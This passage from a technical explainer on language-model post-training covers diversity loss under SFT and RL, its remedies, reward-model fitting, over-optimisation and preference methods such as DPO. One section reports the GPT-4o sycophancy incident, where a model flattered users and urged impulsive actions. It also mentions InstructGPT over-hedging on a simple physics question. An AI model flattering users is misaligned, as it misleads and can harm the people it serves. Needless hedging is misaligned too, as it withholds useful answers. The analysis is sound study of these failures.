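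When Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, output quality fell, and so did the variety of outputs for a given post. Under the formula for the optimum, variety should have risen, because a stronger penalty brings the policy closer to the more varied SFT model. The trained policies were evidently some way from that optimum.

Later work attributes much of the loss of diversity to SFT itself. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured output diversity at every stage of training for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, whose developers released the intermediate models. They sampled 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, including stories, summaries and questions about contested values. The Think version learned from reasoning traces written by two teacher models, and the Instruct version learned from a broader mixture of data. A third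 group, RL-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL. The table gives the change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the pretrained model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | RL | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The largest loss of diversity came from SFT on text from only two teachers, as the averaging argument would suggest. Preference training with DPO greatly reduced diversity only where much of it remained after SFT. The comparison is imperfect because the Instruct version's SFT started from the Think version's SFT checkpoint. The broader data used in the Instruct version's SFT restored a median of 40% of the lost diversity.

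The story prompts show that variety alone is a poor goal. The pretrained model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones, while those of the fully trained Think and Instruct models amounted to about 2.6. Yet an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which had no reward for good stories, kept nearly all the variety but won only about half its comparisons with the pretrained model. The narrowing was also easy to miss from the wording, because the Think model's vocabulary became more varied on the same prompts while its stories became more similar in meaning.

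Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues estimated how much on tasks with checkable results. When they counted only responses that followed the instructions on IFEval, 83% of the measured loss remained, so most of it was a loss of variety among acceptable responses. On a set of short programming exercises, 38% remained.

Many of the 15 tasks were unlike anything RL-Zero was rewarded for, so its 93% is weak evidence that RL does little harm. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, tested models on the tasks they had trained on. Their benchmark, ModeBench, contains problems with many correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, and a program identifies which solution the model has found. For Qwen2.5-3B, the variety among correct solutions fell in 14 of 15 comparisons, which covered five kinds of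 problem and three RL algorithms. On the Python problems, the model could initially solve 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way. After RL, that number fell to as few as 22, depending on the algorithm.

They also tested seven commercial and large open models. On 128 graph problems, all 1,024 of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers were correct, but eight attempts at a problem gave an average of only 1.16 different colourings. Sampling more did not help much, as 500 attempts at Python problems with several hundred possible solutions found between one and four of them. The developers' training recipes are not public, so these results cannot show which stage of training was responsible for the lack of variety.

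### Remedies in supervised fine-tuning

The earlier repairs to the SFT loss gave B no credit. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design*, explain why. At each position, ordinary SFT aims at a distribution that gives the reference token a probability of 1 and every alternative 0. They replace it with

$$Q = \gamma\, \delta_{y^*} + (1 - \gamma)\, \tilde{\pi}$$

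where $\delta_{y^*}$ is the all-or-nothing target, $\gamma$ is the trust in the reference, and $\tilde{\pi}$ shares out the remaining probability. The push on each token's logit is its target probability minus its current one. Reweighting the loss amounts to filling $\tilde{\pi}$ with the model's current probabilities, which gives no new information about the alternatives.

Target-SFT sets $\gamma$ to the model's current probability for the reference token, and takes $\tilde{\pi}$ from a blend of the model and a stronger teacher. Suppose the three answers are tokens, C is the reference, and $\tilde{\pi}$ comes entirely from a teacher that gives B and C a probability of 0.5 each. The target for A, B and C is then 0, 0.45 and 0.55, and the pushes on them are −0.60, +0.15 and +0.45. SFT now raises B, but only because the teacher gives B a high probability. Target-SFT outperformed the alternatives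 in all ten combinations of model and dataset in the paper. All ten involved reasoning, so they do not show how well the method preserves variety in advice or fiction.

GEM, from *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2024), needs no teacher. Its derivation comes from game theory, but Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, prove that it has the same gradient as a modified cross-entropy loss. The modified loss uses a sharpened copy of the model's probabilities, in which likely tokens are even likelier. Suppose the reference token has a probability of 0.9 and the only other two tokens have 0.06 and 0.04. With a sharpening temperature of 0.7, the push on the reference token is about 0.03 instead of 0.10. Because the push weakens sooner, the alternatives keep some probability. The loss still reaches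 its minimum only when the alternatives have none, so the benefit depends on stopping training well before that.

When developers can sample several responses and keep the best, more varied responses improve the result. With Llama-3.1-8B, GEM beat ordinary SFT by 5 points on chat and 8 on code under repeated sampling, and often matched SFT with half as many samples. GEM also reduced the loss of earlier abilities by 83%.

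Klypa and Cherednichenko attribute the narrowing under SFT to the model forgetting what it knew before and neglecting patterns that are rare in the new data. GEM addresses the forgetting. For the rare patterns, they borrow focal loss from computer vision, which gives more weight to tokens the model predicts badly. At a common setting, a reference token with probability 0.1 gets a weight of about 1.22, and one with probability 0.9 gets 0.03. Their TOFU loss multiplies GEM's gradient by this weight. It increased variety while preserving quality across several models and benchmarks, including story continuation. Dynamic fine-tuning instead gives less weight to badly predicted tokens. Neither method distinguishes rare good ideas from mistakes.

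Another option is to change the training data, as *CreativeInstruct* (2026) does by adding tags that mark where creative passages start and end. In every model family tested, this produced stories with more varied structures than a baseline that distils a teacher's text. For Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 32B and Qwen3 8B, it also had the highest score within each family from a writing-quality reward model. On Qwen3 32B, however, the baseline did better on most of the automatic diversity measures.

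### Remedies in reinforcement learning

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) describe the usual reverse KL penalty as a primary cause of lost variety and replace it with forward KL or a symmetric alternative. Before RL, their method collects the starting model's correct responses to problems it solves reliably. The model keeps training on these responses during RL, with no penalty applied on the harder problems. On mathematics and database queries, this beat GRPO both on single attempts and on the chance of at least one success in several attempts. Models trained with reverse KL or no penalty could still solve only about 85% of the problems they had solved before.

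The direction of the penalty cannot be the whole explanation, because GX-Chen and colleagues show that equally rewarded answers also keep their starting odds under a forward-KL penalty. With $\beta = 0.2$, the optimum in the example gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.13, 0.65 and 0.22, so B is still three times as likely as C. The later conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* gives the choice of divergence a larger role in shaping the target, but still argues that forward and reverse KL both tend to concentrate it under common settings. Li, Zhou and colleagues' success may be due as much to rehearsing old solutions as to the divergence.

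GX-Chen and colleagues change the reward instead. Every answer that scores above a threshold receives the reward

$$\bar{r}(y) = r(z) + \beta \log \frac{\pi_0(z)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $z$ is the good answer that the starting policy found most likely. The second term is a bonus for good answers that were unlikely at the start, and it exactly offsets their disadvantage. In the example, C's reward rises from 1 to 1.22 and its probability at the optimum equals B's.

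Inverse-probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the answer's current probability. This removes the factor that made likely answers gain probability faster. Without a penalty, the policy settles at probabilities proportional to the rewards. The next table compares where the policy settles under each objective in the three-answer example.

| Objective | A (poor) | B (good) | C (good) |
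|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the ten writers | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| RL, reverse-KL penalty | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| RL, forward-KL penalty | 0.13 | 0.65 | 0.22 |
| RL, threshold bonus | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| RL, inverse-probability scaling | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Both changes to the reward make B and C equally likely, but each has a drawback. The threshold bonus treats all answers above the threshold alike, so a decent story becomes as likely as an excellent one. With inverse-probability scaling, the model still sometimes writes A, because A's reward of 0.2 is not zero.

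GX-Chen and colleagues tested the threshold bonus on open-ended chat with Qwen3-1.7B. A second reward model, not used in training, gave the responses an average score of 1.32 after GRPO, 1.45 with the bonus and a reverse-KL penalty, and 1.60 with the bonus and a forward-KL penalty. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 3.96, 4.14 and 4.62 respectively, with standard errors of about 0.25, so the gain in variety is suggestive at best. A measure based on similarity in meaning showed no gain.

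The main evidence for inverse-probability scaling comes from a grid world with several equally good destinations. With four destinations, GRPO converged on one, while the scaled version visited all four, and its distribution was about a ninth as far from the ideal. Sinha and colleagues also report less collapse on reasoning and molecule design. The method estimates an answer's probability from how often it appears in a group of samples. Two long stories almost never match word for word, so every story would count as unique, and the scaling would have no effect unless a program first grouped similar ones.

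Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, calculate how probability should be divided among a group of sampled responses given their rewards, and add a loss that moves the policy's relative probabilities toward that division. If a group contains B and C, which have equal rewards, the loss moves their probabilities toward being equal. On hard combinatorial problems, where a solution can be valid but far from the best, this raised average solution quality from GRPO's 40.1% to 43.9%. Keeping several approaches in use during training apparently helped the model find better ones.

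Replay adds SFT to RL training. d'Aliberti and colleagues store one correct example of each distinct solution the model has found, and regularly apply the ordinary SFT loss to all the stored examples, with equal weight regardless of how often the model found each solution. Adding replay to two RL algorithms improved accuracy and variety on ModeBench for models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Replay requires a program that can detect when two solutions differ, which is harder to write for advice than for graph colouring.

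Rewarding variety is the most direct remedy and has the best evidence on open-ended tasks. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) introduces Darling, which combines a quality reward with a measure of how much a response differs in meaning from the others. On five benchmarks of instruction following and creative writing, Darling produced better and more novel responses than RL on quality alone. On competition mathematics, it improved results on both single and repeated attempts. The paper attributes the gain in quality to wider exploration during training, since a model that tries more kinds of response has more good ones to reinforce.

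## Where the sequence-level reward comes from and how it fails

Darling and the other RL methods need a score for each response. For a story or a piece of advice, the judgments behind that score usually have to come from people or other models.

### Judging instead of writing

SFT on human data needs people who can write good responses, but preference training can also use people who can only recognise them. Someone who could not write a good wedding speech can often tell which of two drafts is better. Stiennon and colleagues expected reward models to scale better than SFT on tasks where a good demonstration takes unusual skill or a lot of time. Preference training also allows a model to improve on its teachers, because a labeller can prefer a response that nobody on the team could have written.

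Judging responses carefully still takes work. Before labellers compared two summaries of a Reddit post, Stiennon and colleagues had them write down what each summary seemed to mean without seeing the post. This exposed ambiguities that someone who had read the post might miss. Ouyang and colleagues collected more comparisons per session by asking labellers to rank four to nine responses at once. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 comparisons, but they overlap too much to count as independent judgments. When the team shuffled such comparisons together as separate examples, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data.

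### Fitting a reward model

Both teams fitted their reward models with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each response has a score, and that the gap between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\, y_1) - r(x,\, y_2))}}$$

Here $y_1 \succ y_2$ means a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$. The loss for one comparison is minus the log of the probability the formula assigns to the person's choice. Fitting a reward model is therefore supervised learning with a cross-entropy loss, where the target is a judgment instead of a text.

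Suppose a reward model scores two pieces of advice at 1.2 and 0.4. The gap of 0.8 implies a 0.69 probability that a labeller chooses the first. If the labeller does, the loss is 0.37, and the update pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.31. If the labeller chooses the second, the loss is 1.17, and the update pushes the scores together with a strength of 0.69. The updates balance when 69% of labellers choose the first.

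The gap therefore measures how consistently people choose one response over another, not how much better it is. If 99% of people slightly prefer the tidier of two answers, the fitted gap is 4.6. If one answer contains a dangerous error that only a third of people notice, and the rest choose at random, two-thirds of the choices go to the safe answer and the gap is only 0.69. A learned reward can reflect the importance of an error only as far as labellers notice it.

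Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the formula's result, so comparisons don't determine where zero falls on the scale. Both OpenAI teams shifted their reward models so that human-written responses scored zero on average.

### How far people agree

Labels for open-ended work are noisy. The labellers who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced none of it agreed 77.3%. To test whether reward models merely learned the habits of particular labellers, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) split the labellers into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the unseen group with 69.6%, so they matched a new labeller's choice almost as often as another labeller would.

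Agreement also depends on what people compare. In the summarisation project it ranged from about 85%, for the best labellers on the easiest pairs, down to about 65%, for the weakest labellers on two samples from the same RL policy. RL depends on that last kind of comparison, because it compares each response with others from the same policy. Taking the majority view of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair to cover more pairs.

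Their reward model did detect the kind of error that SFT underweights. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that an action was attributed to the wrong person, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the original 97.2% of the time. When labellers made minimal edits to improve a summary, the model preferred the edited version 82.8% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84.1% of the time.

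### Word overlap as a reward

A reward can score the whole response and still measure the wrong thing. Ranzato and colleagues rewarded word overlap with a reference text, and later teams tested whether people liked the results.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained models to summarise news articles. The model trained by RL on ROUGE alone scored highest of those compared on two versions of ROUGE, but human raters found its summaries the least readable. The model trained on a mixture of RL and the ordinary supervised loss produced the most readable and relevant summaries. The token-level loss improved fluency, which the whole-response reward did not measure.

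Evidence from early translation work is weaker. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reports that RL raised the BLEU score of an English–French system but barely changed human ratings. The BLEU gain was only 0.81 points in the final combination of models, and raters saw only 500 examples, so they might have missed a small real improvement.

Two later studies show more clearly that better translations can score lower on BLEU. In *Human-Paraphrased References Improve Neural Machine Translation* (2020), developers tuned one English–German system to match standard reference translations and another to match paraphrased ones. The second scored lower on BLEU (39.8 against 45.0), but raters judged its translations better. *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics* (2021) used RL on BLEURT, a metric learned from human ratings. BLEU fell for all three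 language pairs that people evaluated, but the translations left out less of the meaning. Fluency did not improve significantly.

Stiennon and colleagues compared ROUGE with a learned reward model by using each to select the best of $n$ summaries from an SFT model, with $n$ up to 2,048, and asking people to judge the selected summaries. Quality peaked at a smaller $n$ and a much lower level with ROUGE than with the reward model. ROUGE agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from SFT models, but only about 50% of the time on pairs from the RLHF model. On the RLHF pairs, the log-probability that an SFT model gave to each summary also did no better than chance, while the reward model agreed with labellers 62% of the time. SFT maximises log-probability, so the supervised objective no longer indicated which summaries were better at this level of quality.

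### Over-optimisation

A learned reward also stops tracking human preferences if a policy is optimised against it too much. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies against an early reward model with KL penalties of different strengths, and had people compare the policies' summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With more optimisation, quality fell increasingly short of the reward model's predictions, until people tended to dislike the summaries it scored highly. The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from the SFT model, while one over-optimised policy reached 250.

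Human labels cost too much to trace such curves in detail. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore let a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people. It labelled 100,000 comparisons, on which the team trained smaller proxy models. They then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

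$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

where $a$ governs the early climb and $b$ the later decline. Both depend on the proxy and on the method of optimisation. Take $a = 1$ and $b = 0.4$ in the RL formula, as an illustration. The gold score is 1.0 at a divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.79 at about 20. By 100 it has dropped to 0.79, and beyond 148 the policy is worse than it was at the start. The proxy score keeps rising throughout.

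Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using samples of up to 1,000 responses, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size stayed close to chance, and repeating the same data four times did not help.

Part of the shortfall arises because selecting for high proxy scores favors responses whose scores are too high by chance. If a proxy score is true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, then on average only half of any gain in the proxy score is a gain in quality. This effect alone would slow the improvement but never reverse it, so the observed decline must have another cause, such as errors that grow larger on responses unlike those in the reward model's training data.

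The KL penalty is the standard protection, but in Gao and colleagues' experiments it only had the same effect as stopping training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. If it holds, developers who use the penalty still have to decide how far to let the policy move.

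Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that decision to the amount of preference data. They treat the quality of each possible response as a random draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and prove that the gain over the starting policy is at most

$$\Delta \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K,\; \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons and $p$ the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy cannot raise the limit. In the most favourable case, $p = 1$, 300,000 comparisons justify a divergence of about 13. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only 38%.

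With a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold judge, this square-root-of-log form accounted for 97–99% of the variation in the results. The proof is less general than this fit suggests, because it assumes that one can learn nothing from comparisons about responses that weren't compared, whereas developers train reward models to generalise to new responses.

Over-optimisation also occurs in methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimisation in RL also describes it in these methods.

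### Length, hedging and flattery

A recurring fault in learned rewards is a bias toward length. When an edit improved a summary by shortening it, people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model did so only 62.6% of the time. Consistent with this, their RL policies wrote longer summaries, and length explained about a third of the larger policy's advantage over SFT. Some of the preference for length was justified, because people also liked the extra coverage within the 48-token limit. In the DPO experiments, correcting for length changed the trade-off between divergence and quality but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

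Labelling instructions can also distort the reward. Ouyang and colleagues told labellers to reward humility about uncertain claims, and suspect that the reward model learned to reward it too strongly. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball straight at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the result.

The best-known failure involved flattery. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation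 that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!* adds that offline evaluations missed the problem. Some testers thought the model seemed slightly "off", but the company launched it because users in live trials had rated it favourably.

A more accurate reward model would not have prevented this, because the thumbs-up ratings were real human judgments of what people liked at that moment. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. The live trials could not catch the error because they relied on much the same kind of judgment. SFT can also teach flattery if the references contain it, but its loss does not reward the model for flattering more than they do. RL keeps pushing the model toward more flattery for as long as that earns a higher score.

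### Rubrics and model judges

A trained reward model does not state its criteria. Many recent methods write them down in a rubric, a list of requirements for the response, and have a general-purpose language model act as the judge. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, prepare the criteria for each prompt before training starts, so that every response to the prompt faces the same test. The reward has three parts:

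- **Rubric score, $s_r$.** GPT-5 writes weighted criteria for the prompt. During training, a smaller model judges each criterion separately as met (1), partly met (0.5) or unmet (0).
- **Code score, $s_c$.** Short programs check explicit constraints, such as a word limit or a forbidden phrase, and the score is the share that pass.
- **Global score, $s_g$.** The judge also marks the whole response out of ten, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1.

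The parts combine as

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

Suppose a speech fully meets a criterion of weight 3, partly meets one of weight 2 and misses one of weight 1. Its rubric score is $(3 + 1 + 0)/6 = 0.67$. If the speech also passes one of two code checks and the judge gives it an overall mark of 8 out of 10, its reward with $\alpha = 1$ is 0.66. During RL, $\alpha$ falls gradually from 1 to 0, because the overall mark separates responses less well once they are all fairly good.

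RL with this reward raised the average score over five benchmarks of instruction following and writing by 4.7 to 8.7 points for four models. In a controlled test on a 7-billion-parameter model, Weng and colleagues changed only the reward:

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Trained reward model (Skywork) | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Global score only | 64.6 | 53.2 |
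| Rubric only | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| All three parts | 69.2 | 59.3 |

The full reward was far better than the trained reward model at teaching the model to follow explicit instructions. Programs can partly check whether a response follows such instructions. On writing, the full reward led by only 0.6 points. A judge's single overall score was the weakest reward for writing, so the written criteria evidently helped. GPT-4.1, another language model, scored WritingBench, and the paper's check against human preferences used only three non-expert annotators.

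### Tournaments

Marking each response separately also becomes less reliable as a policy improves, because its responses become more alike and their marks bunch together. In *ArenaRL*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the spread of marks within a group could be about as small as the variation when the judge marked the same response again. GRPO makes this worse by dividing each mark's difference from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. Marks of 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.86 then give the same advantages as marks of 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, even if the small differences are pure noise. Weng and colleagues left out the division for this reason.

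ArenaRL replaces the marks with a tournament among the responses to a prompt:

1. The policy writes one response by always choosing its most probable token, and samples the others at random.
2. A judge compares each sampled response with the first one, and the results determine the seeding.
3. The responses meet in a knockout bracket, with the strongest seeds kept apart in the early rounds.
4. The order of finish becomes a set of evenly spaced rewards from 1 to 0, from which the software computes advantages.

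A group of 16 needs 30 comparisons, compared with 120 for comparing every pair. The judge makes each comparison twice with the order swapped, because model judges tend to favour one position. In tests with groups of eight, the seeded knockout gave nearly the same result as comparing every pair, with average win rates of 32.5% and 32.9%.

Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to plan trips using tools such as map and ticket searches. Plans from ArenaRL, using groups of 16 responses, won 41.8% of comparisons with plans from strong commercial models. GRPO, which scored each response separately, won 16.4%, the same as the SFT model both methods started from. On three writing benchmarks, ArenaRL averaged 80.3, GRPO 73.6 and SFT 72.2.

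ArenaRL and GRPO differed in more than the form of the reward, because ArenaRL's judge also read the model's reasoning and tool use, while GRPO's judge saw only the final answer. One of the two models that judged the final travel plans had also judged responses during ArenaRL's training. The model judges agreed with people 73.9% of the time, so the gain probably reflects some real improvement, but its size is uncertain.

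Ranking always produces a winner and a loser, even if all 16 responses are equally good or equally bad. The advantages run from about +1.6 to −1.6 whether or not the responses differ in quality, so ranking equally good responses adds noise.

### What the signal costs

SFT needs one good response per prompt and an ordinary training run. InstructGPT's SFT data covered about 13,000 prompts. RLHF needed ranked responses to another 33,000 prompts, plus 31,000 unlabeled prompts for the RL run. Training the largest SFT model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and training its RLHF counterpart took 60. Both were small compared with the 3,640 OpenAI had used to pretrain GPT-3.

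Stiennon and colleagues used thousands of hours of labellers' time for comparisons and about 320 GPU-days for RL on their larger model. Their version of PPO uses four models at once: the policy, the reward model, the frozen starting policy for the KL penalty, and a fourth that predicts the reward to reduce noise. They wanted to test SFT on demonstrations that took labellers the same amount of time to write, but found such a dataset prohibitively expensive, so their results cannot show that comparisons were the better use of that time. However, a fitted reward model can score any number of new responses, while a demonstration supplies only one.

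Model judges replace most of the labelling with computation. Weng and colleagues used no human preference labels, but they scored about 410,000 responses in a run of 800 steps, with a separate judgment for each criterion. They needed 16 GPUs for the judge in addition to the 16 that trained the policy. In ArenaRL, a group of 16 responses to one prompt takes 60 calls to the judge.

RL also needs more tuning than SFT, which mainly requires choosing a learning rate and a number of epochs. Stiennon and colleagues trained each reward model with between three and ten random seeds, kept the best, and then also had to choose the strength of the KL penalty. Ouyang and colleagues found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, and used one with 6 billion parameters. Developers cannot use the reward score to decide when to stop training, because it keeps rising during over-optimisation.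 They have to check the policy during training with fresh human ratings or a judge that was not used in producing the reward.

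## Learning from comparisons without reinforcement learning

Developers can use preference comparisons without RL, either to select or weight the texts that SFT imitates or to train the policy on the comparisons directly. If these methods perform nearly as well as RLHF, much of RLHF's advantage over ordinary SFT probably comes from its data (scored samples of the model's own writing) and less from the policy gradient.

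### Imitating the best samples

In filtered fine-tuning, the SFT model writes several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and SFT continues on the best one. In the earlier example, the model gives the poor answer A 60% of the time and the equally good answers B and C 30% and 10% of the time. If it answers eight times, the chance that all eight are A is $0.6^8$, or 1.7%, so the best of the eight is a good answer 98.3% of the time. A model that learns to imitate these selections has an expected reward of 0.99, up from 0.52, without any policy gradient. B stays three times as likely as C because both get the same reward.

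Reward-weighted SFT keeps all the samples and multiplies each one's loss by a weight. The weight follows from the optimum of KL-penalised RL, $\pi^*(y) = \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta} / Z$. Imitating $\pi^*$ means minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y)$ over responses from $\pi^*$. The software can only sample from the starting policy $\pi_0$, so it corrects for the difference:

$$L_{\text{weighted}} = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[ \frac{e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \log \pi_\theta(y) \right]$$

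With $\beta = 0.2$, a sample of B weighs 55 times as much as a sample of A, and with $\beta = 0.05$ it weighs 8.9 million times as much. A small $\beta$ thus makes the model imitate the top-scoring sample, and it magnifies errors in the reward along with real differences in quality.

Both methods use a whole-response score to choose which responses the model imitates, but the loss on the chosen text is still cross-entropy. If the best of eight summaries contains a clumsy phrase, the model is trained to produce that phrase too.

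Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*, note that a pass-or-fail filter pulls the model toward the average quality of the responses it keeps. They preserve differences in score by writing score thresholds into the prompt, as in "Generate a response with a non-toxicity score greater than 0.85". Each response is a training example for every threshold it exceeds, except those below the median. When using the trained model, the developer asks for the highest threshold. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this method beat the standard offline methods on avoiding toxic text, writing code and recommending products. The responses labelled with the highest threshold are the ones a strict filter would keep, so any improvement over strict filtering has to come from what the model learns across thresholds.

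### Raising one response above another

Filtered and weighted SFT never train on a bad response as such. Sequence likelihood calibration does. *SLiC-HF* (2023) applies it to human preferences, with a loss for a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$:

$$L_{\text{SLiC}} = \max\big(0,\; \delta - \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big) - \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{ref}} \mid x)$$

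The first part falls to zero once the better response's log-probability exceeds the worse one's by the margin $\delta$, and the pair then no longer affects training. The second part is the SFT loss on a reference text and keeps the model near its starting point. The pairs can come directly from a dataset of human comparisons or from the model's own samples after a ranking model has sorted them.

The experiments used the Reddit summaries and human comparisons from Stiennon and colleagues. A 770-million-parameter model generated summaries, and an 11-billion-parameter ranking model chose between them. The win rate in the table is the share of generated summaries that the ranking model ranked above the human reference.

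| Training | Win rate | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 45.0% | 23.6 |
| More SFT, on summaries people preferred | 51.7% | 31.2 |
| More SFT, on the best of 8 own samples | 65.4% | 28.3 |
| Calibration on human comparisons | 82.9% | 41.0 |
| Calibration on ranked own samples | 86.2% | 38.0 |

Imitating its own best samples helped the model much more than imitating the summaries people had preferred, which other models had written. Training on its own samples brought the small model slightly above an 11-billion-parameter SFT model, which scored 62.3%. Adding the worse responses to form pairs gave another large gain.

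The ranking model's scores are a biased measure here, because the model also selected the samples and ordered the pairs. Human raters ranked the methods in the same order on 100 posts but found a smaller benefit from imitation through continued SFT. They gave the SFT model's summaries an average quality of 3.10, those from continued SFT 3.32 and those from calibration 3.82, so continued SFT achieved less than a third of calibration's improvement. Calibration also scored highest when the team compared summaries of similar length.

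Raters then compared the calibrated models with the original project's 6-billion-parameter RLHF model. They preferred the calibrated model's summaries 66% of the time when a pairwise ranking model had ordered its training samples, and 56% of the time, roughly a tie, when a pointwise reward model had ordered them. The calibrated summaries were a little longer, and at the same length the two systems performed about equally well. The underlying models differ too much for this comparison to show which method is better, but it does show that a model can reach RLHF's quality on this task without a policy gradient.

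Calibration on the human comparisons was less stable. The summaries kept getting longer throughout training, which the paper attributes to the unfamiliar text from other models in those comparisons. This did not happen with calibration on the model's own samples.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also trains on pairs, but its loss comes from the RLHF objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same optimum and solve it for the reward:

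$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$, a sum over all responses. But the Bradley–Terry formula depends only on the difference between two rewards, and $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives

$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)} \right)$$

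where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1 + e^{-u})$. This is the loss for fitting a reward model, with the policy's own log-ratio $\hat r(y) = \beta \log (\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_0(y))$ as the reward. Training follows the direction

$$\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(y^-) - \hat r(y^+)\big)\, \big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)\big]$$

The weight on a pair's gradient is large when the policy's implied reward is higher for the rejected response than for the preferred one, and it shrinks as the preferred response's implied reward rises above the other's. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weight.

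The bracket shows how DPO treats small differences between responses. Suppose a person prefers "They pushed the meeting to Thursday" to "They pushed the meeting to Tuesday". The two sentences share every token before the day, so the gradients for those tokens cancel exactly and the whole update falls on the day. SFT on the better sentence would have trained every position. Real pairs seldom share this much text, and when they differ from the first word, the update covers both whole responses.

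In the example with three answers, suppose someone prefers C to A. The bracket then pushes the logits of A, B and C by −1, 0 and +1. DPO therefore doesn't change B's logit, whereas SFT on C lowered it. Adding these pushes once raises B's probability from 0.30 to 0.38, because A loses more probability than C gains. B's probability would rise just as much if B were a terrible answer, because the comparison contained no information about B.

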